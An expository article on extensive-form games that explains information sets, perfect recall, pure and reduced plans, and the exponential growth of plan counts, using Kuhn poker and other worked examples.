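# Pure plans, behavioural strategies and normal-form strategies in extensive-form games

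## Game trees, information sets and memory

An extensive-form game is a mathematical model of a situation in which several players act one after another, sometimes with chance intervening and often without seeing everything that has happened so far. Poker, negotiations and auctions are the usual examples. The model describes the whole course of play move by move, whereas the normal form is a table that lists only the players' complete plans and the payoffs from each combination. In the early 1950s, the Princeton mathematician Harold Kuhn developed the version of the model used today.

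### The tree and what players see of it

The model represents a game as a tree. The root is the beginning of the game, the nodes are positions, and the branches leaving a node are the actions available there. A position includes the whole history of play, so two sequences of moves that produce the same arrangement of pieces on a chessboard lead to different nodes. Exactly one player moves at each node except the terminal nodes, where the game ends. That player may be chance, a fictitious player that represents events such as dice rolls and card deals and picks branches with fixed, known probabilities. Each terminal node has a payoff for every real player, a number that measures how much the player values that ending. Because chance and the players may act at random, players compare expected payoffs. A player's expected payoff is the sum, over all endings, of the probability of each ending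 times the player's payoff there.

In a small example from the lecture notes of Sakos (2025), *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, player 1 chooses X or Y, and then player 2 chooses A or B. The payoffs, player 1's first, are (3, 2) after X and A, (0, 0) after X and B, (1, 1) after Y and A, and (2, 3) after Y and B. If player 2 sees the first move, she can answer X with A and Y with B, but if she does not see it, she has to give the same answer to both. The tree and the payoffs are the same in both cases but the games are different, so the model must also specify whether player 2 sees the first move.

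An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, so she must choose the same action at all of them. Each of a player's positions belongs to exactly one information set. If player 2 sees the first move, she has two information sets with one position each. Otherwise, she has a single information set containing both positions. All positions in an information set must offer the same actions, because otherwise, as Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) note in the textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information*, the player could use the available actions to rule out some positions. They add that information sets cover only what the game tells a player. Player 2 may feel sure that her opponent chose X because she knows how he usually plays, but that inference does not change her information set.

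A game has perfect information if every information set contains a single position. Chess is one. All other games have imperfect information.

### Kuhn poker

The running example is a card game that Kuhn published in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950). He wanted a game small enough to solve completely. Ordinary poker has 2,598,960 possible five-card hands. Kuhn cut the deck to three cards and the hand to one, but kept enough of the betting to give players a reason to bluff. He numbered the cards 1, 2 and 3. Most later authors use a Jack, a Queen and a King, with the King highest, as Farina (2024) does in the MIT lecture notes *Foundations of extensive-form games*.

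Both players put in an ante of $1. The dealer gives each of them one card, face down, and sets the third aside. Player 1 then checks (stays in without betting) or bets $1. If he bets, player 2 either folds, which costs her the ante, or calls by matching the bet. If he checks, player 2 may check as well or bet $1 herself, and in that last case player 1 must decide whether to fold or call. When nobody has folded, the players turn over their cards and the higher one wins. Play can thus take five courses after any deal:

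| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| check | check | | higher card wins $1 |
| check | bet | fold | player 2 wins $1 |
| check | bet | call | higher card wins $2 |
| bet | fold | | player 1 wins $1 |
| bet | call | | higher card wins $2 |

The tree begins with a chance move that has six branches, each with probability 1/6, one for each way of dealing two different cards to two players. Each deal can be played out in five ways, so the tree has 30 terminal positions. Players act at 24 other positions. Player 1 has six at his first move and six more after he checks and player 2 bets. Player 2 has twelve, since she may face a check or a bet after each deal. Including the root, the tree has 55 nodes.

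Neither player sees the other's card, so the player to move cannot distinguish between two positions that differ only in that card. For example, a player 1 who holds the Queen cannot tell whether his opponent has the Jack or the King, so these two positions form one information set. The 24 positions therefore form twelve information sets of two positions each, six for each player. Player 1 has one for each card at his first move and one for each card when he has checked and faces a bet. Player 2 has one for each combination of her card and the check or bet she has just seen.

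Farina suggests some rule changes that make a good exercise because they alter only how positions are grouped into information sets. If the dealer tells player 1 which card his opponent holds, each of his twelve positions becomes its own information set. If player 2 may not look at her own card, she knows only whether player 1 checked or bet, so her twelve positions form two information sets of six. If player 1 may look at his card only after checking, his six opening positions form a single information set, and his later positions are grouped as before. In each variant, the tree still has 55 nodes and the same payoffs.

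### Perfect recall

The variants above change what players learn, but information sets can also represent players forgetting what they have learned. If player 1 looks at his card, checks, and has forgotten the card by the time player 2 bets, all six positions at which he faces a bet form one information set. Most of the theory excludes such cases by assuming perfect recall, which Kuhn introduced in a 1953 paper.

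The formal condition uses a player's record. For a position h, let Xᵢ(h) be the list, in order, of the information sets at which player i has already moved on the way to h, together with the action taken at each. Player i has perfect recall if

Xᵢ(h) = Xᵢ(h′) whenever h and h′ lie in the same information set of player i.

A player has perfect recall if, for each of their information sets, the same sequence of their own earlier information sets and actions leads to every position in the set. If two positions followed different sequences, a player who remembered those sequences could tell the positions apart, so they would belong in different information sets. A game has perfect recall if all its players do.

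Kuhn poker has perfect recall because each player's record of his own past information sets and actions is the same at every position in an information set. For example, when player 1 holds the Queen, has checked and now faces a bet, his information set contains two positions, one for each card player 2 might hold. At both, his record is that he was at the information set "Queen, first move" and checked. If player 1 forgot his card after checking, he would not have perfect recall, because the same information set would then include positions where he had checked with a Jack, a Queen or a King, and his record differs between them.

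This last case also shows why the record has to include information sets as well as actions. Farina and Sakos both state the condition in terms of actions alone. Read literally, that condition would be met by the forgetful player, since his only past action was "check" whatever his card. Sakos avoids this problem by assuming that no two information sets of a player share an action label, so checking with a Jack and checking with a Queen count as different actions. The shorter definition is then equivalent to the longer one.

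The literature contains several other versions of the definition. In *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger proved that those of Kuhn, Selten, Osborne and Rubinstein, and Perea are equivalent, even for games of infinite length. They also cite an earlier result that splits perfect recall into separate requirements: players never forget what they did or what they knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for each player. Perfect recall therefore rules out absentmindedness, where one play passes through the same information set twice. This also follows directly from the formal condition, because the player's record would be longer at the second visit than at the first.

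Imperfect recall, the failure of this condition, means that a player has lost information she once had. It differs from imperfect information, where a player has not seen something, such as the opponent's card. Kuhn poker has imperfect information but not imperfect recall. A game with perfect information cannot have imperfect recall, because each information set contains only one position and so cannot contain two positions with different records.

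There is some dispute about whether perfect recall is a condition on the rules of the game or on the player. Kuhn wrote of what the rules allow a player to remember. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, object that rules can hardly stop anyone from remembering, since memory belongs to the player. Two amateurs who play chess without writing down their moves must rely on memory for the earlier ones, whereas an online platform shows them the full log. Information sets describe only what a player knows at each point, not how much of it the rules supplied and how much the player retained. Battigalli and Generoso propose to model the two separately. The distinction matters little for the mathematics of strategies, which depends on the information sets however they came about.

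### The game from one player's side

Perfect recall has a consequence that nearly all the later computations rely on. Each player's own decisions form a tree, and one can draw that tree without the opponents in it. Farina calls it a tree-form decision process. It has decision nodes, which are the player's information sets, and observation nodes, at which the player learns something and does not act. For player 1 in Kuhn poker it looks like this:

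```
observe own card: Jack, Queen or King
   (the same branches follow each card)
   decide
   ├─ bet ───── no further decision
   └─ check ─── observe player 2
                ├─ checks ── game over
                └─ bets ──── decide: fold or call
```

Player 1's tree has twelve endings, four for each card, compared with 30 in the full game tree. It has six decision nodes, and each of three follows a check at one of the other three. Player 2's tree is flatter because she makes only one decision, after observing her card and player 1's move, so none of her six decision nodes comes after another.

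A player's own decisions form a tree only if he has perfect recall. A tree has one path from the root to each node, so exactly one sequence of the player's own moves must lead to each of his information sets, which is the condition on records. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger formalized this in a theorem. They represent each choice as the set of complete plays in which the player makes it, and show that he has perfect recall if and only if any two of these sets are either disjoint or nested. In Kuhn poker, "check with the Queen" covers six plays (two deals, three continuations), and "call with the Queen" covers two of them. For the player who forgets his card, "call" covers six plays, one for each deal, and only two of them belong to "check with the Queen". The two sets overlap but neither contains the other, so his decisions cannot form a tree.

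### Equilibrium, and the cost of finding one

Let a strategy, for the moment, be any full description of how a player will behave. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff available against given strategies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else. If uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, s* the combination, and s*₋ᵢ the part of it that belongs to the other players, then

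uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ.

In the small game with the hidden first move, X with A is an equilibrium because player 1 would get 1 instead of 3 by switching alone, and player 2 would get 0 instead of 2. Y with B is also an equilibrium, and player 2 prefers it.

A two-player game is zero-sum if the payoffs add up to zero at every ending. In such a game all Nash equilibria give player 1 the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. Kuhn poker is zero-sum, and Kuhn calculated its value as −1/18. With $1 antes and good play on both sides, player 1 loses between five and six cents a hand on average. Kuhn thought this disadvantage plausibly came from having to take the initiative. He also found that good play involves randomising. If player 1 bets only with the King, his bet reveals his card and player 2 will fold. In player 2's only optimal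 strategy, she bluffs one time in three when she holds the lowest card and player 1 has checked.

Much of the work on computing equilibria uses linear programs. A linear program asks for numbers that maximise or minimise a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same numbers, with no products of unknowns. In a zero-sum game written as a table, player 1 chooses probabilities for his rows and the largest number v such that his expected payoff is at least v in every column. Good algorithms for linear programs exist, so the practical question is usually how many unknowns and constraints a game requires.

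The measure of difficulty throughout is the size of the tree, roughly its number of nodes n. An algorithm is polynomial if its running time stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, and a description has polynomial size if its length does. Exponential growth means growth like 2ⁿ, which doubles with each additional node. For n = 55, the size of Kuhn poker, n³ is 166,375 and 2ⁿ is about 36 million billion. Doubling n multiplies the first number by eight and squares the second. Methods that are polynomial in the size of the tree can still take a lot of time or memory, since the tree of a real card game is enormous even when its rules fit on a page.

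A strategy describes a player's behaviour at every one of her information sets. She can fix one action for each of them before play begins, which gives a pure plan. She can also draw one of several such plans at random, or make a separate random choice whenever she reaches an information set. These descriptions may differ in the behaviour they allow and in how many numbers are needed to write them down.

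## Pure plans: one action for every information set

A pure plan is a rule that names one action for every information set of a player. Write ℐᵢ for the collection of player i's information sets and A(I) for the set of actions available at information set I. A pure plan is then a function sᵢ such that

sᵢ(I) ∈ A(I) for every I in ℐᵢ.

The set Sᵢ of all the player's plans is the Cartesian product of the sets A(I), so it contains every way of picking one action from each of them. The definition does not link the choice at one information set to the choice at another. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has six information sets with two actions at each, so each of his plans has six entries. This is one of them:

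| Player 1's card | First move | After checking and facing a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | bet | fold |
| Queen | check | call |
| King | bet | call |

An action is a single entry in this table. A path through the tree is what happens in one hand. For example, player 1 might be dealt the Queen and player 2 the King, and they might then check, bet and call in turn. This path includes the deal and player 2's bet, which are not part of player 1's plan, and it uses only two of the plan's six entries. Someone who watches the hand does not learn what player 1 would have done with the other cards.

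A plan specifies one action for each information set, not for each position in the tree. Player 1 has twelve positions, and a list with a separate action for each could tell him to call with the Queen if player 2 holds the Jack and to fold if she holds the King. He could not follow that list, because he cannot tell the two positions apart. *Game Theory Explorer* (Savani and von Stengel, 2014), a paper on software for drawing and solving games, therefore defines a strategy as one move at each information set. The Bocconi University textbook *Sequential Games* (2026) assigns an action to each history of play, but it does so for games in which the players observe all past moves, so every history is its own information set.

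### From many moves to one choice

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used plans to simplify the description of games. If every player fixes a plan before play begins, without seeing the others' plans, a game of many moves becomes a single simultaneous choice. The book's table of contents, as reproduced by the Mathematical Association of America, lists a section titled "The final simplification of the description of a game".

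*Sequential Games* explains the idea by supposing that each player instructs a trustworthy agent, or writes a computer program, to make all their moves. The agents start at the root, look up the action for the current information set, follow that branch and continue until the game ends. In a game without chance moves, each combination of plans leads to exactly one ending. If there are chance moves, the ending also depends on how they turn out, so each player's payoff is an expected value. These payoffs fill the cells of the normal form.

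Suppose that player 1 uses the plan above, and that player 2 answers a check by betting with the Jack or the King and checking with the Queen. Facing a bet, she calls with the King and folds otherwise. The six equally likely deals then go as follows:

| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Moves | Player 1's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | bet, fold | +$1 |
| Jack | King | bet, call | −$2 |
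| Queen | Jack | check, bet, call | +$2 |
| Queen | King | check, bet, call | −$2 |
| King | Jack | bet, fold | +$1 |
| King | Queen | bet, fold | +$1 |

The results add up to $1, so player 1 wins a sixth of a dollar per hand on average. The normal form has (1/6, −1/6) in the cell for these two plans.

The small game in which player 1 chooses X or Y and player 2 then chooses A or B has a much shorter table. If player 2 sees the first move, she has two information sets and four plans. Let AB stand for "A after X, B after Y", and name her other plans in the same way:

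| Player 2's plan | Player 1 chooses X | Player 1 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| AB | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| BA | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| BB | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If player 2 does not see the first move, her only plans are A and B, and the table has two rows. The table would be the same if player 2 moved first and player 1 did not see her choice, so different trees can have the same normal form. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* (2000) addresses the reverse problem, choosing one tree to represent a given table. Some game theorists hold that the table captures every relevant aspect of the game, a view that *Sequential Games* rejects.

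### Can players decide everything in advance?

Converting the tree to a table assumes that a player loses nothing by choosing a plan before play begins. The argument is that the plan already accounts for everything the player could learn by waiting. Player 1 does not know his card before the deal, for example, but his plan specifies an action for each card. The conversion also assumes that the player can and will carry out the plan.

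One objection is that a player might decide differently on the spot than in advance. In the table above, Y with BB is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 gets 2, and would get 0 by switching to X, since player 2 plans to respond to X with B. Player 2 gets 3, her highest possible payoff. But if player 1 did choose X, player 2 would get 2 from A and 0 from B, so she would have good reason to drop her plan, which she cannot do in the game as the table represents it.

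*Sequential Games* makes the same point with a firm that considers entering a monopolist's market. If the firm stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist gets 2. If it enters, a price war gives the firm −1 and the monopolist 0, while peaceful competition gives each of them 1. Staying out is a best response to a monopolist who plans to fight, and planning to fight doesn't reduce the monopolist's payoff as long as the firm stays out. These two plans are therefore an equilibrium of the table, although fighting would make the monopolist worse off once the firm had entered. Stricter definitions of equilibrium exclude such plans.

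Battigalli, Di Tillio and Samet (2012) argue in *Strategies and interactive beliefs in dynamic games* that a binding commitment, even a secret one, is itself a move and should appear in a larger tree. If the tree contains no such move, the players cannot commit themselves, so player 2 cannot bind herself to BB beforehand. Taken strictly, this means that the simultaneous choice of plans is a mathematical device and does not describe anything the players do.

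A related difficulty arises when a player observes a move to which she had given probability zero. The usual rule for updating probabilities then gives no answer, so she has to form new beliefs. When she evaluated her plans in advance, this case carried no weight in her expected payoff, so any action she planned for it seemed as good as any other. Once the move has happened, one action may be clearly better. These objections concern information sets that the player did not expect to reach. At an information set that she reaches with positive probability, a player with perfect recall has no reason to revise a plan that was optimal in advance, provided her view of the other players' strategies was right.

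The assumption that players carry out their plans holds by construction if an agent or a program makes the moves for them. People who make their own moves, as at a card table, can slip or change their minds. Battigalli and colleagues conclude that for such players, a plan can only be a belief about what they would do in each situation.

### Reduced plans

In the example plan for Kuhn poker, player 1 bets with the Jack and with the King. Since he never acts again after betting, his entries for facing a bet with these two cards cannot affect the game. A reduced plan is a pure plan without the entries that its own earlier actions make unreachable:

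| Player 1's card | First move | After checking and facing a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | bet | – |
| Queen | check | call |
| King | bet | – |

Four pure plans share this reduced plan, because each of the two deleted entries could be "fold" or "call". If player 1 bets with every card, all three of his later entries are deleted, and eight pure plans share one reduced plan. If he checks with every card, he keeps all six entries.

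An entry is deleted only if the player's own actions in the plan rule it out. If player 1 gets the Jack, he will not use his entries for the Queen in that hand, but they stay because this results from the deal rather than his plan. Player 2's answer B after X in the small game also stays, because even if player 1 never chooses X, nothing in her own plan prevents it. In Kuhn poker, player 2 moves only once per hand, so her reduced plans are the same as her pure plans.

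Deleting these entries loses no information about how the game can end. For games in which players observe all past moves, *Sequential Games* proves that two plans of a player lead to the same ending against every combination of the others' plans exactly when they have the same reduced plan. If two plans lead to different endings against the same opposing plans, their paths from the root separate at some position. The opponents act identically there, so the player's two plans must specify different actions at that position. Both plans allow the position, so their reduced plans differ. Conversely, if the reduced plans differ, the two plans specify different actions at some position that both allow. The opponents can steer play to that position, and the endings will then differ.

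Plans with the same reduced plan therefore produce identical rows or columns in the normal form, and merging these gives the reduced normal form. Gatti, Panozzo and Restelli (2018), in *Efficient evolutionary dynamics with extensive-form games*, give an example in which player 1 can end the game immediately with the action L₁ or continue and perhaps make one of two further decisions. Four of player 1's eight pure plans begin with L₁, and merging them into one row, labelled L₁* with a star for the missing entries, leaves five rows. Replacing a player's equilibrium plan with another that has the same reduced plan gives another equilibrium, so merging removes only duplicate equilibria. Many authors also merge plans that always give the same payoffs but lead to different endings. The two definitions can differ only if different endings have the same payoffs for every player.

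The terminology varies. Gatti and colleagues use "plan" for what Savani and von Stengel call a "strategy", and "plan of action" sometimes means a reduced plan. Computer scientists who study sequential decisions use "policy" for a rule that assigns an action to each state. Here, a pure plan specifies an action for every information set, and a reduced plan omits the unreachable ones. "Strategy" is the broader term and also covers random choices. The normal form is also called the strategic form.

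### Why keep entries that the plan makes unreachable?

It seems odd that player 1's plan should specify what he does after checking with the King if he intends to bet with it. In everyday life, people plan for events outside their control and ignore situations they mean to avoid. By that standard, only the reduced plan counts as a plan.

One reason to keep the full version comes from the way players can work out what to do. Consider another game from *Sequential Games*. Ann can stay out, in which case she and Bob get 2 each. If she goes in, each of them chooses between a Chopin concert and a Mozart concert without seeing the other's choice. Ann gets 3 and Bob 1 if both choose Chopin, Ann gets 1 and Bob 3 if both choose Mozart, and both get 0 if they choose differently. Ann believes that Bob would choose Chopin with probability q. She starts with the last decision, where Chopin is worth 3q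 to her and Mozart 1 − q. Chopin is better if q is above 1/4. She then compares the better of the two with the 2 she gets by staying out, and goes in only if q is above 2/3. Ignoring ties, her plan is:

- stay out, but choose Mozart if in, when q is below 1/4
- stay out, but choose Chopin if in, when q is between 1/4 and 2/3
- go in and choose Chopin, when q is above 2/3

This procedure gives Ann a full plan even when she stays out, because she has to know what she would do after going in to value that option. The textbook also gives an objection to this defence. Ann could compare three options from the start: staying out, going in for Chopin and going in for Mozart. If q is below 2/3, staying out is best, and she never needs to choose a concert. Both ways of planning are reasonable, but only the first produces the extra entry.

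Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that the usual interpretation of a strategy does not fit the way game theorists use the concept. A strategy specifies an action even for situations that the player intends to avoid, which his own plan need not do. In Rubinstein's view, such an action expresses what the other players expect him to do if he departs from his plan.

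Kuhn poker shows why these expectations matter. Suppose that player 1 plans to bet with every card. To judge this plan, he has to know whether player 2 would bet if he checked. That depends on how she expects him to respond. If she expects him to fold, she can bet with any card and win his ante, but if she expects him to call, betting with the Jack will only lose her more money. The entries in player 1's plan for facing a bet supply this expectation, even though the plan never has him check.

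On this reading, some entries in a plan describe a player's intentions and others describe the other players' opinions about him. With three or more players, the formalism also assumes that all the others hold the same opinion, since each information set has only one entry. Rubinstein's objection does not affect the mathematics, but it makes it hard to regard a pure plan as something that one player simply chooses.

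The entries for information sets that a plan itself rules out can still be read as instructions if the player might make a mistake. Player 1 may mean to bet with the King but check by accident, and he then needs to know what to do if player 2 bets. However, it is unclear why anyone should expect a player who has already departed from the plan by mistake to follow the rest of it.

Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, describe plans and behaviour separately. A player's plan consists of his beliefs about his own actions at each point in the game. His behaviour is what he would actually do at those points, which may differ from the plan. A player is consistent if the two agree, and rational if he is consistent and his plan is optimal given his beliefs about the others. Most earlier models used a single object for plan and behaviour, so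 they could not represent a player who departs from his plan.

They illustrate this with their version of the concert game. Suppose Bob believes that Ann's full plan is "stay out, but choose Mozart if in". She then goes in. Bob can treat this as a slip and still expect her to follow the rest of her plan, in which case he chooses Mozart. Or he can conclude that she meant to go in. That makes sense only if she hopes for the Chopin concert, the one outcome that gives her more than staying out, so he chooses Chopin. His best reply depends on whether he still expects her to choose Mozart, even though she would never have reached that choice under her original plan.

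If players treat every unexpected move as a one-off slip, they reason by backward induction, which solves a game from its last decisions to its first. Battigalli and De Vito prove this for games with perfect information in which no relevant payoffs are tied. They assume that players plan optimally, that they expect the others to follow their plans from now on whatever has happened before, and that they never stop believing this of one another. The players' plans are then those of backward induction, and if they also carry out their plans, so is their behaviour. Under forward induction, players instead look for a sensible purpose behind each unexpected move. In one of the paper's examples, Ann and Bob take turns and either of them can end the game. Both theories predict that Ann ends it at her first move. If she continued instead, Bob would stop under backward induction but continue under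 forward induction. Observing only the predicted play therefore can't show which theory is right, because Bob never gets to move.

Separating plans from behaviour can also change what follows from believing that the other player is rational, as Battigalli and colleagues found in games with two successive moves. In the small game, suppose player 1 is sure he will choose Y and believes before the game that player 2 will act rationally. If her plan is a fact about her, his belief covers both entries in her plan, so he must expect A after X, which makes X his best choice. If the model contains only her actual moves and his beliefs about them, his initial belief concerns just her answer to Y, because he gives X probability zero. He may still think that she would answer X with B, and then Y is optimal for him. To rule this out, one has to assume that he would still believe in her rationality if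 he chose X.

Bonanno, in *Rational play in games*, goes further and describes only the actual course of play and the players' beliefs at the decision points they reach. His approach needs no entries for unreached situations, but his aim is also more modest, since he describes how rational players behave and does not look for an equilibrium in strategies.

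## Why the number of plans grows exponentially

However one interprets the entries of a pure plan, counting the plans takes only multiplication. Because the set Sᵢ contains every combination of actions, its size is the product of the numbers of actions at the information sets:

|Sᵢ| = ∏ |A(I)|, with one factor for every I in ℐᵢ.

In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions at each, and therefore 2⁶ = 64 pure plans. A seventh such information set would double this to 128. In general, a player with two actions at each of m information sets has 2ᵐ pure plans.

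This growth comes from the number of information sets rather than the number of actions. A player with one information set and a thousand actions has a thousand plans, while a player with ten information sets and two actions at each has 1,024. The count can stay small in a large tree if the player has few information sets. But von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002) note in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games* that the number of information sets usually grows in proportion to the number of nodes. In that case, the number of pure plans is exponential in the size of the tree.

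### Counting reduced plans

Reduced plans omit the entries that a plan's own earlier actions make unreachable, so counting them takes addition as well as multiplication. Let r(I) be the number of ways to fill in a reduced plan from information set I onwards. The player chooses one action a at I. Depending on what she then observes, her next decision may come at any of several information sets, and the plan needs instructions for all of them. Write N(I, a) for the collection of these next information sets. Then

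r(I) = Σ ∏ r(J), where the sum runs over the actions a in A(I) and the product over the J in N(I, a).

The product is 1 if no further decision follows. The total number of reduced plans is the product of r(I) over the information sets where the player may make her first move. *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning* (2024) counts reduced plans this way, working through a player's decision and observation points. The method requires perfect recall because, without it, the player's own decisions do not form a tree.

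In Kuhn poker, player 1 has three information sets where he faces a bet, one for each card. He can fold or call at each, so r = 2 there. At his first move, betting contributes 1, since he has no further decision, and checking contributes 2. That makes r = 3 for each card and gives him 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 reduced plans. Player 2 never moves twice, so her count stays at 64.

Kuhn obtained the same totals in 1950 by coding each plan as three digits, one for each card. Each of player 1's digits can take three values (check and fold, check and call, or bet), and each of player 2's can take four. Kuhn found the resulting table unwieldy and discarded every plan that never does better than some other plan, such as calling with the lowest card. This left eight plans for player 1 and four for player 2. The reduced plans depend only on the tree, whereas this further reduction also depends on the payoffs.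 It may remove far fewer plans in another game.

The recursion also gives the five reduced plans in the example from Gatti and colleagues, 1 for ending the game at once plus 2 × 2 for continuing. In a game from Savani and von Stengel, player 2 observes one of three moves by player 1. After one of these moves, she can choose a, or choose b and later decide between g and h, which makes three possibilities. After each of the other two, she has a single binary choice. She therefore has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 reduced plans, compared with 16 pure plans.

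### Three shapes of tree

How much the reduction helps depends on the structure of the player's decisions. Suppose first that she has up to k opportunities to stop, and the game goes on only if she continues. She has 2ᵏ pure plans but only k + 1 reduced ones, because a reduced plan specifies only when she stops, if ever. With twenty opportunities, there are 1,048,576 pure plans and 21 reduced ones.

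Suppose that chance sends one of l signals, and the player sees it and chooses between two actions. She has 2ˡ pure plans. She also has 2ˡ reduced plans, because none of her own actions makes a signal impossible. The tree has a root, l decision positions and 2l endings, so twenty signals give a tree with 61 nodes and more than a million reduced plans. In the lecture slides *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, von Stengel uses this shape, with the opponent's moves as signals, to illustrate exponential growth. Player 2's decisions in Kuhn poker also have this shape, with six signals, one for each combination of her card and player 1's move.

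Most games lie between these extremes. Suppose that the player chooses between two actions, then makes one of two possible observations, then chooses again, and so on until she has made d choices. Each information set leads to four others, one for each combination of action and observation, so the total number is

1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(d − 1) = (4^d − 1)/3.

A reduced plan needs only some of these entries. One entry selects one of the two actions at the first decision. Two observations can follow that action, so the plan needs two entries for the second decision, then four for the third. In total it has 2^d − 1 entries, each with two possible values, so there are 2^(2^d − 1) reduced plans. The recursion gives the same number, because each additional round squares the previous count and doubles the result.

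| Choices d | Information sets | Pure plans | Reduced plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 128 |
| 4 | 85 | about 4 × 10²⁵ | 32,768 |
| 5 | 341 | about 4 × 10¹⁰² | 2,147,483,648 |

With m information sets, 2^d equals √(3m + 1), so the player has 2ᵐ pure plans and 2^(√(3m + 1) − 1) reduced plans. The reduction roughly replaces m in the exponent with its square root. This makes the number of plans much smaller, but it still grows faster than any fixed power of m.

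Von Stengel and colleagues used games of this kind in computational experiments. Two players alternate, each choosing between two actions, and each knows all earlier moves except the opponent's latest one. Player 2's decisions have the shape just described. In a tree with N nodes and an odd number of moves on each path, player 1 has about 2^(√N/2) reduced plans and player 2 has half as many. The paper's introduction gives estimates of 2^√N for reduced plans and 2^N for pure plans, omitting constants in the exponents.

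They chose these games partly because the reduced normal form omits so many entries that it looks manageable. In a tree with 255 nodes, Player 1 has 256 reduced plans and Player 2 has 128, and a solver using the resulting table took an average of 25 seconds on a 400 MHz Pentium. Adding one more move to each path gives 511 nodes and increases Player 2's reduced plans from 128 to 32,768. At that size, the solver's matrix was too large to store.

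### Actions add, observations multiply

The recursion adds over actions and multiplies over observations because the player chooses her actions but not her observations. Once she chooses between stopping and betting, she needs no instructions for what would have followed the action she rejected. But if she might see either of two cards, her plan needs an action for each, and she can combine any action for one card with any action for the other.

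Von Stengel and colleagues call two information sets parallel if the same sequence of the player's own actions leads to both. A plan that allows one also allows the other, so the player must consider every combination of choices at the two sets and of any choices that come later. The chain of stopping decisions has no parallel information sets, whereas when the player observes one of l possible signals, all l information sets are parallel.

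A player who observes nothing during the game has no parallel information sets either. Each action leads to at most one further decision, so the recursion contains only additions. Each of her reduced plans corresponds to a different course of action that she can follow to the end, so she has at most as many reduced plans as the tree has endings. In the example from Savani and von Stengel, player 1 may move several times but learns nothing about player 2's moves, so his reduced plans are the lists of actions that he can take.

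### Rules, tree and table

Short rules can produce an enormous normal form, but this involves three separate kinds of growth.

If Kuhn poker were played with a deck of c cards, all of different rank, there would be c(c − 1) possible deals. Play after each deal has nine positions, so the game tree would have 9c(c − 1) + 1 nodes, including the root. The standard three-card game has 55 nodes. With 52 cards there would be 23,869, which a computer can search almost instantly.

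The word game Jotto has a very large game tree. One player picks a secret five-letter word, and the other guesses words and learns after each guess how many letters it shares with the secret. *Computing Strong Game-Theoretic Strategies in Jotto* (Ganzfried, 2011) uses a dictionary of 2,833 words. A simple count of the possible courses of play gives 2,833 × 2,833!, a number with more than 8,500 digits. Ganzfried merges courses of play that leave the guesser with the same set of possible words, but the dictionary still has 2^2,833 subsets, or about 10⁸⁵³.

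*Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) studies a version of Twenty Questions in which an opponent picks the hidden item. For a list of 25 items and a limited choice of questions, the tree had 3,763 information sets. It took five to six hours to build because a language model had to supply the questions and answers. If the questioner had just two questions to choose from at each information set, he would have 2^3,763 pure plans.

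The counting formulas describe this second growth, from the tree to the plans. In the 52-card version of Kuhn poker, each player has two information sets per card and therefore 4⁵² pure plans, about 2 × 10³¹. Player 1 has 3⁵² reduced plans, about 6 × 10²⁴. Going from three cards to 52 multiplies the number of nodes by about 434, but neither player's list of plans would fit in any computer's memory.

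The third increase comes from combining the players' plans in the normal form. Two players with 64 plans each need a table of 4,096 cells, and reduced plans bring this down to 27 × 64 = 1,728. With p players who have M plans each, the table has Mᵖ cells. However, the table is no larger than the tree if every player moves exactly once without seeing any earlier move and chance plays no part, because each cell then corresponds to one ending of the tree.

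A single plan is small compared with the set of all plans. It has one entry for each information set, so it is never longer than a list of the tree's positions. Some plans can be described much more briefly, as in Ganzfried's example of a game with 2¹⁰⁰ information sets at which the player always takes the first of two actions. Nobody could write out all the entries, but a one-line program can carry out the plan, and 100 bits are enough to identify an information set. Most plans have no such short description. With m binary decisions there are 2ᵐ plans but fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, and at least half of the plans need a program of m − 1 bits or more. The normal form is unwieldy because it needs a separate row or column for every plan, including plans that no sensible player would use.

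### Sizes of real games

Ferrando and Kohn (2026), in *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel*, model a plate appearance, the contest between one pitcher and one batter. The pitcher chooses one of two pitch types and one of four locations, which gives eight options. The batter decides whether to swing without seeing that choice, and chance then determines the result. A hit or an out ends the contest. Otherwise the pitch counts as a ball or a strike, and play continues until there are four balls or three strikes, which takes at most six pitches. In real baseball, a foul ball with two strikes leaves the count unchanged, so a plate appearance has no maximum length. Ferrando and Kohn leave out this rule to keep the tree finite.

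Ferrando and Kohn give an upper bound on the number of information sets. Eight pitch choices, two batter actions and two results that let play continue make 32 combinations per pitch, so they use the bound 32⁶, about a billion. This gives at most 8^(32⁶) pure plans for the pitcher and 2^(32⁶) for the batter.

The exact number is considerably lower. The number of possible histories that lead to b balls and s strikes is 16^(b + s), the number of sequences of pitches and batter's actions, times the number of orders in which the balls and strikes can come. Summing over the twelve possible counts gives 11,170,849 information sets for each player. The pitcher therefore has 8^11,170,849 pure plans, a number with about ten million digits, and the batter has 2^11,170,849, a number with about 3.4 million digits.

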